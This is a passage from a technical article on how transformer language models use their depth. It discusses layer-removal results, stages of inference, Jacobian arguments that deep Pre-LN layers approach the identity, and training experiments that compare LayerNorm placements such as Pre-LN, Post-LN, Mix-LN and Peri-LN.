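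*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow parts of the network, while accuracy on reasoning tasks relies heavily on deeper layers. This can be consistent with the finding that late layers only refine the current token, because that refinement can still determine whether a long solution stays correct. The paper also finds that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can change how much reasoning depends on the deeper layers, so the division of work across layers depends partly on training.

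### The same computation in smaller steps

A deeper network could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one cannot do, or it could spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, predicting the large model's residual stream from the small model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the large model did entirely new work in its late layers, the small model's residual stream should predict those layers poorly.

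The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests why deeper models might tolerate more layer removal. If each layer takes a smaller step, removing one matters less. Smaller steps may still be useful, however. In a regression on 132 openly released models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher on a set of benchmarks even after accounting for width. Depth therefore seems to help, though the models also differ in ways the regression did not include.

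### Stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of the division-of-labour explanation in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with up to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on a million tokens of varied text. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and also swapped neighbouring layers.

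The models kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changing the final layers also did considerable damage. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that some neighbouring layers don't depend on their order, which fits the finding that late layers work largely independently.

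Lad and colleagues propose that computation passes through four stages. In the earliest, which they call detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. Each attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece.

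The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers on the stream at each layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions at that peak, so the stream contained information about meaning that the model had not yet turned into a prediction.

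From about the middle of the network, during prediction ensembling, many neurons (single units inside MLP sublayers) jointly turn these features into likely next tokens. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the network's depth. The provisional prediction approaches the final one fastest where the number of prediction neurons rises.

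Suppression neurons then outnumber prediction neurons in the last layers, and the MLP sublayers' outputs get larger. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features and candidate tokens that are no longer needed. This would help explain why the last layer is so hard to remove when the layers just before it are not.

Lad and colleagues also trained classifiers on the activity of 32 neurons of each type to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model itself. The relevant information is therefore spread over many neurons, which may be why losing one layer does little harm. But a classifier can use information that the model never uses, so this is only indirect evidence that the neurons jointly determine the model's prediction.

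The boundaries between the stages are less firm than their names suggest, and Lad and colleagues present the scheme as a hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues object that attention to the five preceding tokens declines gradually, which could mean that attention either reaches further back or covers more tokens. Their own skipping experiments support a sharper division near the middle. Both groups agree that the later layers are mainly involved in predicting the next token.

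### Is refinement a job or a limitation?

A layer that can change the residual stream only slightly may be able to do little more than refine a nearly complete prediction. Li and colleagues argue that Pre-LN gives deep layers smaller gradients, which makes them less effective. On this view, the late stages that Lad and colleagues describe are what weakly trained layers ended up doing, and better-trained layers might do something more useful. Lad and colleagues found the same stages in five model families, but all five use Pre-LN, so this result cannot show that the stages would exist without it.

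Normalization may not be the only cause. The last few layers still make large contributions, as removing the last layer had already suggested. Late layers also behave differently in models with the same design. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and number of layers but different training data. Lad and colleagues found fewer prediction neurons in Phi-1 than in the later Phi models, and Phi-1's provisional predictions approached its final one more slowly.

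Csordás and colleagues also found that the training objective affects how many layers a network uses. They trained some small transformers to predict both the questions and the answers of arithmetic problems, and others to predict only the answers. The networks trained only on answers used more of their layers when processing the answers, though the group judged this by eye from four examples. The questions are essentially random, so a network that must predict them may use capacity to spread probability over many possible numbers. When the group fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, its use of depth hardly changed, with or without the questions in the training objective. If the objective does affect the use of depth, it must therefore do so mainly during pretraining.

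### Comparing released models

The Qwen 3 models use Pre-LN, as the Llama models do, but their depth profiles differ. The contributions of late layers decline less than in Llama, especially in Qwen 3 14B. Qwen 3 32B differs most clearly. Csordás and colleagues found that it uses all its layers and that its early layers are less important than its late ones. The early layers seem to collect information without building on each other's results from previous tokens. The model starts to combine information across the text only from about layer 40 of 64, and much of this happens in a single layer. Its last layers still have little effect on future predictions. Pre-LN evidently doesn't determine the depth at which a model does most of its computation, though all of these models show the decline at the end.

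Models that normalize differently provide a more direct test. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes many open models, documents that OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, applies RMSNorm after each attention and MLP sublayer instead of before it. The normalization acts on the sublayer's output before the addition:

x ← x + RMSNorm(F(x))

This design differs from both Pre-LN and Post-LN. The residual stream is still an unnormalized sum, so it can grow with depth and weaken the influence of late layers. But the learned gain in the normalization now directly sets the size of each sublayer's output. A larger output no longer requires larger weights inside the sublayer, which removes one reason weight decay might keep late outputs small.

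The published abstract of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that, across Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first. OLMo 2 does not normalize the input of each sublayer, so if the finding holds as strongly for it as for Llama, such normalization cannot be necessary for weak deep layers. The finding would still be consistent with the broader argument that late layers are weak because the residual stream grows. However, the abstract gives no separate figures for OLMo 2, and the Qwen results show that a general statement can hide large differences between models.

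Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, so they would also be a useful comparison, but neither Csordás and colleagues nor Lad and colleagues measured them. Thus, no detailed comparison of released models isolates the effect of normalization, and OLMo 2 and Gemma also differ from Llama in their training data and other design choices.

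## The theory of why deep Pre-LN layers should approach the identity

There is no clean comparison among released models, so the case against Pre-LN rests partly on mathematics. The basic argument is that a growing residual stream pushes the derivative of late layers towards the identity matrix, and this holds for untrained networks. Sun and colleagues argue for a stronger version, in which the stream grows exponentially, but their equations do not imply exponential growth, and such growth would undermine the argument.

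### The derivative of one sublayer

The Jacobian of a sublayer is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. It describes how a small change in the input alters the output. If the Jacobian is the identity matrix I, a small change in the input produces the same change in the output.

A Pre-LN sublayer computes y = x + F(LN(x)). The first x contributes I to the derivative, and the chain rule gives the rest:

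∂y/∂x = I + J_F · J_LN

Here J_F is the derivative of F with respect to its normalized input, and J_LN is the derivative of the normalization. Suppose the entries of x have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and ignore the learned gain. Normalization then turns x into z = x/σ, and Li and colleagues derive

J_LN = (1/σ) · (I − zzᵀ/d)

The factor 1/σ appears because a fixed change matters less to a larger vector. Adding 1 to an entry changes the normalized entry by about 1 if σ is 1, and by about 0.1 if σ is 10. The term zzᵀ/d removes changes along x itself, because lengthening x leaves the normalized vector as it was. That is one direction out of several thousand, so Li and colleagues drop it:

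∂y/∂x ≈ I + J_F/σ

J_F depends only on the weights and on a vector of standard size. A larger stream therefore shrinks the second term without enlarging J_F, and the Jacobian moves towards I. Training can counteract this by giving later layers larger weights, so the argument holds only if the weights do not grow along with the stream.

In an attention layer, F also depends on other positions in the text. The derivative of one position's output with respect to another position's stream contains only the part divided by σ, not I. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late layers have a weak effect on future tokens, but it does not fit the sharp drop in that effect near the middle of the network.

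### The same calculation for Post-LN

A Post-LN sublayer computes y = LN(x + F(x)), which gives

∂y/∂x ≈ (1/σ) · (I + J_F)

where σ is now the standard deviation of x + F(x). The factor 1/σ multiplies the identity as well, so a gradient on its way back to the early layers has no path around it. If F's output is as large as the stream and independent of it, σ is √2 at every sublayer. In a 12-layer network with 24 sublayers, the factors multiply to (1/√2)²⁴, or 1/4,096. Li and colleagues observed σ growing above 1 during training and conclude that gradients vanish before they reach the early layers.

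Multiplying only the 1/σ factors overstates how much the gradient shrinks, because I + J_F can enlarge it. If F is a random linear map whose output is as large as its input, I + J_F enlarges a typical gradient by a factor of √2 and the normalization shrinks it by the same factor, so its size doesn't change. Gradients vanish only if the normalization shrinks them more than I + J_F enlarges them, which the 1/σ factors alone do not establish.

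The measured gradients nevertheless follow the predicted pattern. Li and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in normalization and recorded each layer's gradient at the start of training. Under Post-LN, gradients were large in the deep layers and almost vanished in the early ones. Under Pre-LN, they were healthy in the early layers and smaller in the deep ones.

A small gradient doesn't necessarily make a layer learn slowly. Li's and Sun's groups both trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that the gradients of query and key weights can differ greatly in size from those of value weights. They suggest that such imbalances explain why transformers are so often trained with adaptive optimizers like Adam.

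### A worked example

For untrained networks, Liu and colleagues add up independent layer outputs of equal variance. Extending this calculation gives the angle by which each layer turns the stream. If the token's initial vector and every layer's output have variance 1, the stream entering layer l has variance l. The layer's output is almost at a right angle to the stream, because independent random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always are. The output is 1/√l as long as the stream, so it turns the stream by about arctan(1/√l).

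| Layer | Variance of the stream | Output length relative to stream | Turn | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45.0° | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 35.3° | 0.196 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 26.6° | 0.148 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 | 19.5° | 0.108 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.25 | 14.0° | 0.078 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.18 | 10.0° | 0.056 |

Most of the decline happens early. Between layers 16 and 32, the relative length of the output falls only from 0.25 to 0.18.

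The example also provides a baseline for measured distances. Sun and colleagues report that nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B have an angular distance below 0.2 from the preceding layer. Every layer after the first is already below 0.2 in the example, so distances that low can occur without a failure of training. For Llama-2-13B, they report distances that approach zero across the last third of its 40 layers, while the example gives 0.05 to 0.06 for those layers. If the measured distances are really much lower than that, training must have made those layers rotate the residual stream less than simple accumulation would.

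Each late layer in the example turns the stream only slightly, but layers 17 to 32 together turn it by 44 degrees, almost as far as layer 1 alone. The total turn from the second half of the network barely changes with depth, and would be 45 degrees in a network of 320 layers. A model could therefore tolerate the loss of any one late layer and still depend heavily on the late layers as a group.

Each layer in the example also contributes the same share of the final vector's variance, 1/33, even though late layers change their own input less than early ones do. Early layers have more influence only because later layers use their output. We can estimate how much more by assuming that each J_F is a random rotation, which preserves length. Backpropagating through layer l then multiplies the squared length of a typical gradient by 1 + 1/l. Over 32 layers these factors multiply to 33, so the gradient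 is √33, or about 5.7, times as long at the bottom of the network as at the top.

### A proof for untrained networks

Men and colleagues give a more formal version of this argument in an appendix to *ShortGPT*. They start from Xiong and colleagues' result that, at initialization, the expected squared length of a token's vector after L Pre-LN layers lies between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d. The vector's length therefore grows in proportion to √L.

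Next, they argue that the length of a sublayer's output does not grow with depth, because its input has a standard size. They then bound the cosine of the angle between the stream before and after the addition:

cos(x_L, x_{L+1}) ≥ ‖x_L‖/‖x_{L+1}‖ − ‖f_L‖/‖x_{L+1}‖

As L grows, the first ratio behaves like √(L/(L+1)) and approaches 1, while the second behaves like 1/√(L+1) and approaches 0. The cosine therefore approaches 1, so deep layers barely change the direction of the residual stream.

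The second ratio covers the worst case, in which the output points against the stream, so the bound is conservative. In the worked example, it gives a cosine of at least 0.81 at layer 32, but the actual cosine is 0.98.

Men and colleagues state that their analysis covers only randomly initialized models, but that trained models show the same high similarity between the inputs and outputs of deep layers. Training can break one step of the argument, which is that the outputs have a fixed length. This step depends on the weights being about the same size in every layer, and in GPT-2 XL they are not.

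### What near-identity layers preserve

The benefit of layers close to the identity is hard to separate from their weakness. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied networks of feedforward layers without attention, mostly before training. For each layer, it calculated the ratio of the size of the layer's own part of the Jacobian to the size of the identity part. Like the shares that Liu and colleagues calculated, this ratio falls with depth under Pre-LN, here as 1/√l, and stays constant under Post-LN.

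The ratio determines how much information gradients lose passing through the network. Each weight matrix and nonlinear function scales some directions more than others, and a long product of them preserves only a few. Everett measured this with the effective rank, which is high when a matrix scales all directions equally and low when a few dominate. As depth increased, the effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian collapsed under Post-LN but levelled off at a moderate value under Pre-LN.

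The rank collapsed just the same when Everett removed the term zzᵀ/d from the derivative and left the network's outputs unchanged. The term could have contributed to the collapse because, under Post-LN, it makes every gradient pass through a matrix that removes a direction. But it accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to drop it.

Everett then trained such networks to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. Pre-LN networks trained successfully at every depth and initial weight size tested. Deep Post-LN networks with large initial weights fell to 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Because CIFAR-10 is an easy task, this shows only which networks can train, not which make good use of their depth. In Everett's account, Pre-LN preserves rank for the same reason that it makes deep layers ineffective. Liu and colleagues similarly traced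 stability and weak late layers to one cause.

The same analysis suggests why late layers might work independently of each other. The network's Jacobian is a product of one factor per layer, each equal to I plus the layer's own part. Expanding this product gives a sum over paths, each of which goes either through or around each layer. In the worked example, the average path, weighted by squared size, passes through only about 3 of the 32 layers. If the layer's part were as large as the identity at every depth, the average path would pass through 16. Everett argues that short paths make a network behave like a collection of shallow networks whose layers do not build on one another. This resembles what Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Everett also cautions that a small gradient does not necessarily have a small effect on what the network learns.

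### The lemma and theorem of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues try to establish how fast the stream grows and how that growth affects the whole network. They assume that the stream entering each layer, the stream between its two sublayers and the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. In their proof, they also assume that attention spreads almost evenly over all tokens.

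Their Lemma 3.2 gives the variance of the stream entering layer l as

σ_l² = σ₁² · Θ( (1 + 1/σ₁)(1 + 1/σ₂) … (1 + 1/σ_{l−1}) )

and places the variance after L layers between Θ(L) and Θ(exp(L)). The symbol Θ means "grows at the same rate as, up to a constant factor". The variance therefore grows at least linearly and at most exponentially.

Theorem 3.3 concerns the Jacobian of the whole network, from the first layer's input to the last layer's output. It bounds the norm of this matrix, the most by which it can lengthen any vector:

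‖∂y_L/∂x₁‖ ≤ product over layers of (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²)

A and B depend on the network's dimensions, the length of the text and the size of the weights, but the theorem treats them as constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the product stays below a constant M regardless of the number of layers. If the variance grows linearly, the bound is Θ(L). Sun and colleagues conclude from the exponential case that the deeper layers of very deep networks behave nearly as identity maps. They therefore propose LayerNorm Scaling to slow the growth of the variance.

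### How fast does the stream really grow?

The calculations below use the equations from Sun and colleagues but do not come from a published critique. A reader can repeat them with a pocket calculator.

Write v_k for the variance σ_k². Without the hidden constants, the lemma's formula amounts to the rule

v_{k+1} = v_k · (1 + 1/√v_k) = v_k + √v_k

Starting from 1, the variance rises to 2, 3.4, 5.3 and 7.6, and reaches about 250 at layer 32. Each step raises √v by roughly one half, so v grows quadratically, as k²/4. Replacing the 1 with another constant changes only the coefficient.

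The exponential figure is a valid but loose upper bound. The proof obtains it by replacing every σ_k with σ₁, which keeps the growth factor at its first and largest value. Starting from 1, the variance would then double at every layer and exceed two billion by layer 32, compared with 250 under the rule itself.

Even quadratic growth conflicts with the assumptions. The proof's formula keeps the term 1/σ_k, which comes from a correlation between the stream and the layer's output. But Sun and colleagues assume the two are independent, which makes the correlation zero and the growth in variance linear, as in the worked example. Everett's measurements support linear growth in untrained networks. In the usual feedforward sublayer with two weight matrices, the average outputs of different layers were uncorrelated, and the length of their sum grew roughly as the square root of depth. When Everett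 left out the second matrix, they partly aligned and the length of their sum grew in proportion to depth.

In trained networks, layer outputs need not stay uncorrelated with the stream, and Csordás and colleagues found that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B tend to add vectors that point along it. But correlation alone cannot make the variance grow exponentially. If no layer's output is longer than c, then l layers can lengthen the stream by at most l · c, even if all the outputs point the same way, so the variance can grow no faster than l².

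Exponential growth therefore requires outputs that grow in proportion to the stream. This happens in networks without normalization, because a larger input produces a larger output. Noci and colleagues calculated that in such a network, with linear activations and evenly spread attention, the squared length of the average token vector grows fourfold with every layer. Multiplying every sublayer's output by 1/√L keeps the total growth near a factor of 7.4 (e²) at any depth. Pre-LN prevents the fourfold growth at initialization by giving every sublayer an input of standard size.

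The residual stream of a trained Pre-LN network can still grow exponentially if later layers have larger weights. But the layers' outputs then grow as fast as the stream, so their relative size no longer shrinks. If the growth of 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL came from outputs at right angles to the stream, each output would have to be about 30% as long as the stream and would turn it by 17 degrees, at both layer 4 and layer 40. Exponential growth therefore weakens the argument for near-identity layers, because it removes the reason to expect later layers to turn the stream less.

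It also conflicts with Theorem 3.3, which treats A and B as constants. Both increase with the size of the weights. If the weights grow enough with depth for the outputs to grow as fast as σ_l, A/σ_l stays roughly constant instead of shrinking, and M no longer bounds the product.

### What the theorem establishes

The printed proof of the linear case uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation. If the variance is l, then σ_l is √l, and each factor in the product is 1 + A/√l + B/l, but the proof has A/l in place of A/√l. With the correct factor, the logarithm of the product is close to the sum of A/√l, which is about 2A√L, so the bound grows roughly like exp(2A√L). Even with A/l, the product grows like L^A, which equals L only if A is 1. The exponential case has the same error, but it is harmless there because the product converges either way.

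The corrected bound is very loose. For 32 layers with A = 1 and B = 0, it is about 4,500, whereas a typical gradient in the worked example grows by a factor of 5.7. Realistic constants make it even looser. With the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, a text of 4,096 tokens and a weight standard deviation of 0.02, the printed formula gives an A above 100,000. The stream's σ would have to be far larger than A for the bound to imply that any layer is close to the identity.

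Better constants would not solve the main difficulty, which is that a bound on the whole product does not force each factor to be near the identity. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, so its norm is 1. If the Jacobians of a hundred layers were all 90-degree rotations, their product would also have norm 1, well below any M, although no layer would be near the identity. The converse also fails, since in the worked example each layer's Jacobian approaches the identity while the gain of the whole network keeps rising with depth.

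The argument for near-identity layers therefore has to be made layer by layer, as in the derivation of I + J_F/σ. It requires only that the stream grow faster than J_F, and linear growth is enough. But with linear growth the layers approach the identity slowly, and the second half of the network still turns the stream by about 45 degrees. The mathematics supports a gradual weakening of individual layers, but not the collapse of nearly all deep layers into identity maps that Sun and colleagues describe when they compare ordinary Pre-LN with their remedy.

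### Why a near-identity layer can still matter

A Jacobian close to the identity does not guarantee that a layer changes its input only slightly. A layer that adds the same fixed vector to every input has a Jacobian of exactly I, because the added vector does not depend on the input. Yet that vector could raise the score of one token so much that the model always predicts it. The Jacobian describes how a layer responds to changes in its input, so it does not measure how much the layer contributes to the prediction.

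Small outputs can also be decisive. In the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, a vector only 3% as long as the stream changed the odds between two tokens fifteenfold. Training selects directions for their effect on the prediction, but the bounds in this theory depend on lengths and average over directions, so they are the same for that vector as for one of equal length that has no effect.

These points leave open whether late layers are useful. The theory alone cannot show that they are useless, and a network with small late updates may be working as the division-of-labour explanation predicts.

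### The Jacobians of Llama-2-7B

Sun and colleagues also looked for the effect in a trained model, Llama-2-7B. They computed the Jacobians of layers at different depths, averaged each over many tokens and plotted the results as heatmaps. The diagonal stood out more with depth and the off-diagonal entries faded, which they interpret as a clear collapse towards identity mappings.

The trend is in the direction the theory predicts, but a heatmap is a poor way to judge how close a large matrix is to the identity. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries. Adding a random number of about 1/64, or 0.016, to every entry of the identity matrix would be almost invisible next to the ones on the diagonal. Yet together these additions would produce a vector as long as the input and turn a typical input by 45 degrees, as much as the first layer of the worked example does.

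Averaging over tokens makes this worse. If an entry is 0.016 for half the tokens and −0.016 for the other half, it averages to zero, although it affects every token. If the signs were random, the average over 1,000 tokens would typically shrink to about 0.0005. The fading could therefore mean that late layers respond weakly to their input, or that their response varies more from token to token. A better test would measure the size of the non-identity part relative to the identity for each token, then average the results.

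Sun and colleagues also measured the variance of the residual stream in a Pre-LN model with 130 million parameters and 12 layers. The variance stayed fairly stable in the shallow layers throughout training, but in the deep layers it rose substantially after about 2,000 steps, reaching up to 175 in the last layer. Accumulation at initialization cannot explain this late rise, so training must have produced it. The peak is also far above the 12 or so that the worked example would give.

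They describe the growth across layers as exponential at three points during training, but it is hard to identify a growth law from twelve layers. A variance that rises from 1 at the first layer to 175 at the last could grow by 60% per layer or in proportion to roughly l²·¹. The two curves differ mainly in the middle. At layer 6, the exponential would be at about 10 and the power law at about 42.

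They found that angular distances decrease with depth in the same kind of model. If the residual stream lengthens quickly but turns little, the layers' outputs must point largely along it. Such outputs lengthen the stream, which weakens the relative effect of every later layer. Pre-LN allows this because nothing resets the stream's length, but the derivation of I + J_F/σ doesn't explain why training would produce such outputs.

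## Training experiments that move the normalization

Finding out whether a network would use its depth better with its normalization elsewhere requires training networks that differ only in where the normalization is placed. Theory and measurements on released models can't settle the question. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024, mostly with small models and short training runs.

### A matched pair of small models

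Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters each on 2.2 billion tokens of web text. The only difference was that one used Pre-LN and the other Post-LN. Models this small can't do MMLU, so they fine-tuned both and tested them on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, with one layer deleted at a time.

In the Pre-LN model, deleting almost any layer after the first made a negligible difference. In the Post-LN model, deleting any one of the first eight layers had little effect, while the last three were critical. The angular distances followed the same pattern. They shrank gradually with depth under Pre-LN, while under Post-LN they were smallest in the first three layers and then grew with depth. The gradients at the start of training also fit this pattern, since they were large in the deep layers under Post-LN and in the early layers under Pre-LN.

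This is the clearest evidence that placement affects which layers are removable, and the division-of-labour explanation gives no reason to expect it.

But Post-LN only moved the removable layers, since about eight of the twelve were still individually dispensable. The Post-LN model also predicted no better, with a perplexity of 26.95 against 26.78 for Pre-LN. Post-LN therefore seems to leave about as much capacity unused in the early layers as Pre-LN may leave in the late ones.

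The shares that Liu and colleagues calculated for untrained networks suggest why. Under Post-LN, if every sublayer's output is as large as the stream it joins, each addition and normalization halves the share of variance that comes from everything earlier. After the last eight of the 24 sublayers, the token's initial vector and the first eight layers together account for only 1/256 of the final vector's variance. Under Pre-LN, they would account for 17/25 if the initial vector and all sublayer outputs were equal in size. The direct contribution of early Post-LN layers therefore nearly disappears, though these layers can still matter through their effect on later ones.

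The removal test was not very sensitive, and perplexity would have been a better measure. Random guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Easy, and a fine-tuned Pre-LN model nearly twice the size of the 130-million-parameter models scored only 40%. The smaller models probably had little accuracy to lose, so removing layers could have damaged them while causing only a "negligible" drop.

### A larger pair that did not last

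Men and colleagues compared Pre-LN and Post-LN at a more realistic size, with 32 layers and a stream of 2,048 entries. During training, the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output tended to be higher under Pre-LN. They planned to train on 200 billion tokens, but the Post-LN model diverged after about 26 billion, meaning its loss stopped improving and did not recover. They did not delete layers from either model.

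The timing suggests that the learning rate caused the divergence. Each training step used 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, so the divergence came around step 3,100. The warm-up had ended at step 3,000, when the learning rate reached its peak of 0.0004.

In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) steadily raised the learning rate until training failed, to find the limit for each design. A Post-LN network with 64 sublayers, the same depth as Men and colleagues' model, failed at about 0.0003. The Pre-LN network failed at 0.00765, about 25 times as high. The exact limit depends on width and other settings, but a peak rate well below the limit for Pre-LN can easily be too high for Post-LN.

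The choice of learning rate complicates most comparisons of Pre-LN and Post-LN. If both networks get the same rate, Post-LN may fail for a reason that has little to do with how it uses depth. If each gets its own best rate instead, the networks differ in learning rate as well as normalization. In the 32-layer pair, the Post-LN network worked for little longer than the warm-up, so the two working networks can be compared only over that period.

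### Mix-LN

Li and colleagues proposed Mix-LN to even out the gradients. It uses Post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN in the rest, so a 24-layer network has six Post-LN layers followed by 18 Pre-LN layers.

The Post-LN layers also delay the growth of the residual stream, because they rescale it to a standard size until the switch to Pre-LN. In the earlier worked example, where every layer adds an output of variance 1, the stream entering layer 7 has variance 7 under Pre-LN and 1 under Mix-LN. Layer 7's output is therefore 0.38 times as long as the stream under Pre-LN and equally long under Mix-LN. By layer 24, the two ratios are close, at 0.20 under Pre-LN and 0.24 under Mix-LN. Mix-LN should therefore help the middle layers much more than the last ones.

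In a 130-million-parameter model, Li and colleagues found larger angular distances under Mix-LN than under Pre-LN in all but the final two layers. Deleting deep layers also lowered the ARC-Easy score more under Mix-LN.

Mix-LN also had the lowest perplexity at all four sizes in the main experiment:

| Parameters | Post-LN | Pre-LN | Mix-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 35.18 | 34.77 | 33.12 |
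| 130 million | 26.95 | 26.78 | 26.07 |
| 250 million | diverged | 21.92 | 21.39 |
| 1 billion | diverged | 18.65 | 18.18 |

The intact model predicts better and also loses more when layers are removed, as expected under the training-shortfall explanation. The larger loss alone could mean only that the network is fragile. But the intact model's perplexity falls by just 2.5% at one billion parameters, a modest improvement that is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pre-LN wastes a large part of the network.

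The result also depends on how many layers use Post-LN. At one billion parameters, a quarter of the layers was the best share tested. Using Post-LN in half the layers raised perplexity to 18.86, slightly worse than plain Pre-LN.

The gains after fine-tuning look larger. For the 250-million-parameter models, the average over seven tests rose from 36.9 under Pre-LN to 41.3 under Mix-LN. More than half of this gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the score rose from 38% to 56%. About 62% of the correct answers on BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always answers "no" scores 38%. A change in the model's default answer could therefore account for much of the rise. At one billion parameters, where both models scored about 62% on BoolQ, the average rose only from 43.0 to 44.7.

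Li and colleagues also tuned the one-billion-parameter models on human preferences, and Mix-LN reached a higher final reward (1.32 against 0.75). Mix-LN made little difference in image classifiers, raising the larger classifier's accuracy from 75.99% to 76.40%.

### Mix-LN against a stronger baseline

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested whether Mix-LN still helps when combined with two existing techniques for stabilizing training. Scaled initialization gives every sublayer smaller initial output weights in deeper networks. Scaled embeddings enlarge the token vectors that enter the first layer. The table gives perplexity for models with 130 million parameters.

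| Setting | Pre-LN | Mix-LN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 32.18 | 29.95 | 2.23 |
| Scaled initialization | 30.63 | 29.77 | 0.86 |
| Scaled initialization and scaled embeddings | 31.28 | 31.19 | 0.09 |

The Pre-LN baseline in this experiment is 32.18, far from the 26.78 in the main experiment, though the models have the same nominal size. The runs must have differed in some other way, so the results in this experiment are comparable only with each other.

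Scaled initialization gave Pre-LN about 70% of Mix-LN's improvement without moving any normalization. A large part of Mix-LN's advantage over the plain baseline may therefore come from a better start to training. Still, the remaining perplexity difference of 0.86 is about 3%, similar to the gain in the main experiment.

Scaled embeddings made both designs worse but hurt Mix-LN more, which is why the two nearly tie in the last row. Mix-LN with scaled initialization gave the best of the six results. Li and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so a difference as small as 0.09 could easily be chance.

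### Mix-LN at larger sizes

Mix-LN becomes harder to train as models grow. To keep a 7-billion-parameter model stable, Li and colleagues reduced the Post-LN share to 6.25%, or two of the 32 layers, and they recommend a longer warm-up at this scale. The model still had a lower perplexity than its Pre-LN counterpart, but the run stopped after 13,000 steps and 1.7 billion tokens, which is very early for a model of this size. A network with two Post-LN layers is also nearly an ordinary Pre-LN network.

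Mix-LN diverged at 350 million and one billion parameters in later experiments by Sun and colleagues, whose group includes all three people who proposed it, although it had worked before at one billion. The stress test by Chen and Wei helps to explain how both results are possible. With 64 sublayers, Mix-LN tolerated a learning rate of up to 0.00086, almost three times the limit for Post-LN but only about a ninth of the limit for Pre-LN. Li and colleagues had used 0.001 for their smaller models and 0.0005 for the one with a billion parameters. These rates are so close to the limit that small changes in the set-up could decide whether a run diverges.

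The current text of *Mix-LN* also contains tables of perplexity improvements over Pre-LN for LLaMA models with one and seven billion parameters and for Qwen2.5-0.5B. These improvements come from LayerNorm Scaling, a separate method that shrinks the normalized input of deeper layers, and not from Mix-LN, although the first table appears in the same part of the paper as the 7-billion-parameter run.

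### Normalizing what each sublayer adds

Putting normalization on the stream itself is what makes Post-LN and Mix-LN hard to train. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, studied a design that leaves the stream alone and normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer:

x ← x + LN(F(LN(x)))

It also normalizes the token vectors before the first layer. Google's Gemma 2 and an older design called Sandwich-LN normalize in the same two places around each sublayer.

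The output normalization limits how fast the stream can grow. If every sublayer adds a vector of about the same variance, the variance of the stream rises linearly with depth. Kim and colleagues measured the stream in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Under Pre-LN, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth before training, but the growth became exponential during training and the variance reached extremely large values. Under Peri-LN, the variance stayed much more moderate.

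The worked example showed that late layers still weaken when the stream grows linearly and all outputs have the same size. But the learned gain in the output normalization lets training enlarge the later outputs directly, as in OLMo 2.

Kim and colleagues tested this in 24-layer models with 400 million parameters. Before training, the angular distances between layers were very similar under Pre-LN and Peri-LN. After 30 billion tokens, the distances were smaller in the Pre-LN model than in the Peri-LN and Post-LN models, meaning its stream was more redundant. The learned gains in Peri-LN started near 1 and came to differ with depth. When the group fixed all of them at 1, the deeper layers contributed less. This supports the idea that late layers weaken when their outputs don't grow as fast as the stream.

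They did not delete any layers, so their result is only about the direction of the residual stream. Hinostroza and colleagues' deletion experiments showed that angular distance is a poor indicator of how much a layer matters to the prediction.

The experiment with fixed gains also suggests that stronger deep layers are not the main reason Peri-LN predicts better than Pre-LN. If they were, fixing the gains should have removed most of the improvement, but Peri-LN still had a lower training loss and fewer sudden spikes in the gradient. Letting the gains vary improved the loss only slightly more.

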